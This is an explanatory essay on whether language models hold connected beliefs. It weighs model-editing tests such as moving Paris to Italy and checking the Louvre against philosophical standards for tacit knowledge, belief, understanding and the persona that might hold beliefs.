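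### Failures that come from the edit

Budding (2025) warns in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that an edit may miss the state the model normally uses, because tracing can point to the wrong layer and several layers may store the same fact. If three layers can each supply "France" and the researcher edits one, the answer about the Louvre may come from the other two. The model's facts could then be well connected through the copies the researcher didn't edit.

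An edit could also change the right weights and still fail, because the model may not have learned to revise its beliefs when its weights change. In their critique of model editing, Hase and colleagues grant that if a model can hold coherent beliefs, some setting of its weights should make it believe that Paris is in Italy and adjust its other beliefs to match. But they see little reason to expect a few training steps on one sentence to find that setting, since earlier training never required the model to revise its beliefs. They do mention one sign that models learn to weigh evidence, since during finetuning models sometimes rely more on data that helps them predict later data.

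An edit may change the wrong expression of a belief. A model can show 80% confidence that Paris is in Italy by giving the word "Italy" a probability of 80%, or by always writing "Italy, I am 80% sure". An edit that raises the word's probability might not change the confidence the model states in writing, and nobody knows whether the probability or the written statement better reflects what a given model believes.

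Bayes' rule shows how much these doubts weaken a failed test. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the model's facts about Paris are connected or isolated. Suppose also that an edit to a connected model carries over to the Louvre 30% of the time, and that an isolated model gives the new answer by accident 5% of the time. With these invented figures,

P(isolated, given a failure) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%

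P(connected, given a pass) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 86%

If we start with a 50% probability that a model's facts are connected, a failed test barely changes it, while a pass is fairly strong evidence that they are. But the strength of that evidence depends on accidental passes being rare, and they can happen when unrelated facts share parameters, as Budding points out, or when training documents state the consequence being tested. If a model with isolated facts passed 20% of the time, a pass would raise the probability of connected facts to only 60%.

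### One cause behind many answers

Even a mapping that really is isolated might count as knowledge, depending on what knowledge requires. Budding takes a standard from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 described tacit knowledge as lying between two extremes. At one extreme, a system consults a rule or fact that someone has written down, such as a database entry for the capital of France. At the other, its behaviour merely fits a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat" equally well, and its correct answers don't show whether it uses either. When a system has tacit knowledge, nobody can simply read the rule off it, but some structure inside it carries out the rule.

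Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge:

- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs stand for something, as sentences about Paris do.
- **Causal systematicity:** when several answers follow a common pattern in meaning, one internal mechanism, a "causal common factor", produces them all.
- **Syntactic structure:** the inputs that belong together share a property that sends them to this mechanism.

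Davies thought that the kind of network behind today's models fails the last condition. Such a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs have no exact property in common. Budding replies that similarity is enough, because language models give related words nearby vectors, which the models tend to process in the same way. Budding credits this to the embedding layer, which first turns tokens into vectors. That can't be the whole explanation, because the embedding layer gives a token the same vector in every sentence. Later layers would have to bring "the City of Light" close to "Paris".

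The editing test checks for something close to causal systematicity. ROME's edits carried over to most paraphrases and mostly didn't affect other subjects. Budding regards this as compelling but preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge.

However, Davies defines systematicity relative to a pattern, and the pattern here is one fact in many wordings. A model that says Paris is in France meets the standard if one internal change makes it say "Italy" however we phrase the question, while it still says Lyon is in France. It fails if every phrasing needs its own change. Questions about the Louvre, Notre-Dame and the Sorbonne belong to a different pattern, things located in Paris. A model could have tacit knowledge of where Paris is but not of how that bears on the Louvre. So by this standard, failing the Louvre question doesn't show that the model lacked knowledge of where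 Paris is.

Some philosophers would say that tacit knowledge isn't knowledge, a dispute that Budding sets aside. Knowing the capital of France seems to require a concept of France. People can also use a belief in many situations, while they use their tacit knowledge of grammar mainly to form sentences. A fact about Paris is similarly narrow if a model uses it only to answer questions that name Paris.

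### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more than a common cause. They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way in which a model marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark to decide what to write. The more fully a representation meets four requirements, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. Applied to "Paris is in France", they come to roughly this:

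| Requirement | What would satisfy it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A probe reads the sentence as true, and gets most other settled facts right | The probe does no better than chance on settled facts |
| Coherence | It reads "Paris is not in France" as false, and "Paris is in France and Proust was French" the same way in either order | Adding "not" or reordering the sentence gives conflicting results |
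| Uniformity | The same probe works for "seven is larger than two" | Every subject needs its own probe |
| Use | Switching the mark to "false" makes the model deny that Paris is in France | Switching the mark makes no difference |

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because true statements about settled facts tend to share other properties, such as being easy to check online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that were right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. They also report weak evidence against uniformity, since the direction that separates true from false statements about cities seems to differ between positive and negative statements. Better tools might still find a pattern common to both.

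Coherence is the requirement that matters most in the Louvre example. True statements never contradict one another, so a lookup table of truths would be coherent even with no links between its entries. Once an edit makes one entry false, it can contradict the others. If an edited model's answers put the Louvre in Paris, Paris in Italy and the Louvre in France, they are incoherent. But the requirements apply to a model at one time, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how its beliefs should change when someone changes its weights. The contradiction therefore counts against the edited model, but doesn't show that the original model had no belief about Paris.

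They also cite the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that isolated "beliefs" that don't cohere with each other would not be beliefs. This is probably the best support for the idea that an isolated mapping can't be knowledge, but it works only if coherence requires a believer to be able to infer one belief from another. If beliefs only have to be consistent, isolated entries can qualify.

### Three tiers of understanding

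Beckmann and Queloz ask about understanding instead of belief, and take it to consist in seeing connections. They distinguish three tiers, and the model that says Paris is in France faces a different test at each:

- **Conceptual understanding** joins different descriptions of one thing. The model has it if every name for Paris leads to the same internal state, and that state affects what the model writes. Separate states for separate names would defeat the claim.
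- **State-of-the-world understanding** joins concepts through facts that could have been otherwise. The model has it if its representation of Paris, however a prompt brings it up, activates its representation of France. The claim fails if "France" comes from the wording "Paris is in" and the representation of Paris plays no part.
- **Principled understanding** joins many facts under one rule, such as that a building in a city is in that city's country. The model has it if one mechanism gives the right country for any building, including an invented museum. The claim fails if the model can do this only for buildings it has read about.

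The Louvre test bears mainly on the rule. A model might fail it and still have a single concept of Paris, linked to France.

Their clearest example of principled understanding is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 after 112, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. It first memorised its training examples, then developed a circuit that turns each number into an angle and adds by rotating around a circle. Researchers tested memorisation alone by disabling this circuit, then tested the circuit alone by disabling everything else. They found that the circuit had formed while the memorised answers were still there.

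Large models keep such mixtures. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route responds to words like "plays" and makes sports in general more likely, while another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely. Beckmann and Queloz compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. If the comparison holds, a model's answer about the Louvre can depend partly on its information about which country Paris is in, whereas the argument from the failed test assumes that the answer either depends on that information or doesn't.

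A mechanism can also work correctly but be outweighed by other influences on the model's answer. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of simple arguments correctly, yet models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as "all vegetations are institutions". "Paris is in Italy" is also an absurd premise. A model might correctly apply the rule about buildings and cities to conclude that the Louvre is in Italy, but the familiar "the Louvre is in France" could outweigh that result.

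There is some evidence that factual recall relies on a model's more specialised weights. One study that Beckmann and Queloz describe separated weights that many different inputs rely on from weights that matter only in particular cases. Removing the specialised weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and the answering of questions from memory, but largely spared logical reasoning and the answering of questions from a supplied text. This suggests that stored facts are more like entries in a lookup table than reasoning is. But related facts may still share specialised weights. For example, every question about Paris might use the same few weights, which would still look specialised when averaged over text on all subjects.

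### A model of many speakers

*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a state can represent something without being a belief. For this reason, the paper does not rest its case on the easiest argument that models have beliefs: many of them can name the capital of France, so we naturally say that they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. The paper argues that beliefs are distinguished by their standard of correctness. We call a belief correct if it is true, but pretraining rewards a model for predicting what some author wrote, true or not.

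*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses an imaginary encyclopedia to show what this could mean. Some of its writers believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single, unnamed writer. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles and had it write new ones. Of the new articles, 31% fitted the first kind of writer, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third.

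The network had learned to represent what kind of author wrote an article. A probe could identify the kind from the network's internal state partway through the article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, 89% of the statements it produced were ones that such authors believe. But the network as a whole had no beliefs about which statements were true. Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a model trained on conflicting authors to have beliefs as a whole, and that "these beliefs exist only for individual agents being modeled in context".

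A language model may imitate many speakers with different beliefs rather than hold a single set of beliefs. This would be a serious problem for every test that edits a model's belief about where Paris is, because these tests are meant to detect connections within a single set. The model's training text includes the words of geographers, novelists, liars and people who mean Paris, Texas. An edit comes without context, so, as Hase and colleagues note, it is unclear whose beliefs it changes. It may put Paris in Italy for the speaker the model imitates in response to one prompt, but leave it in France for the speaker who answers the question about the Louvre. The model would then fail the test, but a pass would be no more informative, because the words "Imagine that Paris were in Italy" may simply lead the model to imitate a speaker who believes it is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception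 Detector for AIs* (2025) supports part of this view, arguing that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play.

The challenge is strongest for disputed claims. The encyclopedia's authors disagree by design, but almost everyone who writes about Paris agrees on where it is, so there is little need for a model to learn a different location for each speaker. The variety of speakers also doesn't explain why a model would store the Louvre's country separately from Paris's, since the same people write about both.

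### Who would hold the belief

One reply is that the model as a whole has no beliefs, but something else might. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe how researchers' view of these systems has changed. In early accounts, a model played any character its text called for. More recently, researchers have emphasised that later training shapes one character in particular, a helpful assistant, whose behaviour the model predicts by default.

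The philosopher David Chalmers argues that the model itself is a poor candidate for a mind because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest candidates are the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, and two others that take the persona into account. On any of these views, the editing methods test different things, because an edit in the prompt changes one conversation while an edit to the weights changes the starting point for all of them. To test the assistant's beliefs, a researcher should ask about both Paris and the Louvre while the model is playing the assistant.

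Whether the assistant's answers fit together well enough to reveal a belief is something researchers can measure. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability, some for a decision and some for a bet. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed

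logit P(yes) = α + β logit(z), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The numbers α and β are fixed for each question, and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Rewording the same choice as a bet also changed the degree of belief at which these weaker models acted, an effect that almost disappeared in the strongest model.

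This is good evidence against the claim that models have no stable beliefs, though the questions didn't ask the models to speak as anyone else. It doesn't show that the beliefs are connected, because each z concerns a single unknown, such as whether one patient has kidney disease. A model could consistently answer all 16 questions about which country Paris is in and still store the Louvre's country as a separate fact.

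Smolin and Wilder also found that a model can reach different beliefs in different conversations, even with the same weights and evidence. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning.

### People are inconsistent too

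People aren't perfectly coherent. A person may say that an event is 60% likely and then refuse a bet on it that pays two to one. But people are coherent enough that it is useful to talk about their beliefs, so Herrmann and Levinstein don't require perfect coherence of models either. Some incoherence is even sensible because, as Hase and colleagues point out, working out every consequence of a new fact takes time that an agent could spend on its other goals.

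Someone who hears that a friend has moved from Paris to Milan may still dial +33, the French country code, the following week. This one mistake doesn't show that the caller didn't know where the friend lived, because people often miss consequences of what they know.

The comparison is limited because people can often notice such a conflict and correct it. Beckmann and Queloz regard it as distinctively human to be able to override a rule of thumb and look for a simpler account that fits more of the facts. The caller who dials +33 needs only a reminder. A researcher could likewise remind an edited model that the Louvre is in Paris and see which of its conflicting answers it gives up. When Slocum and colleagues confronted their finetuned models with contradictory facts, the models often kept both.
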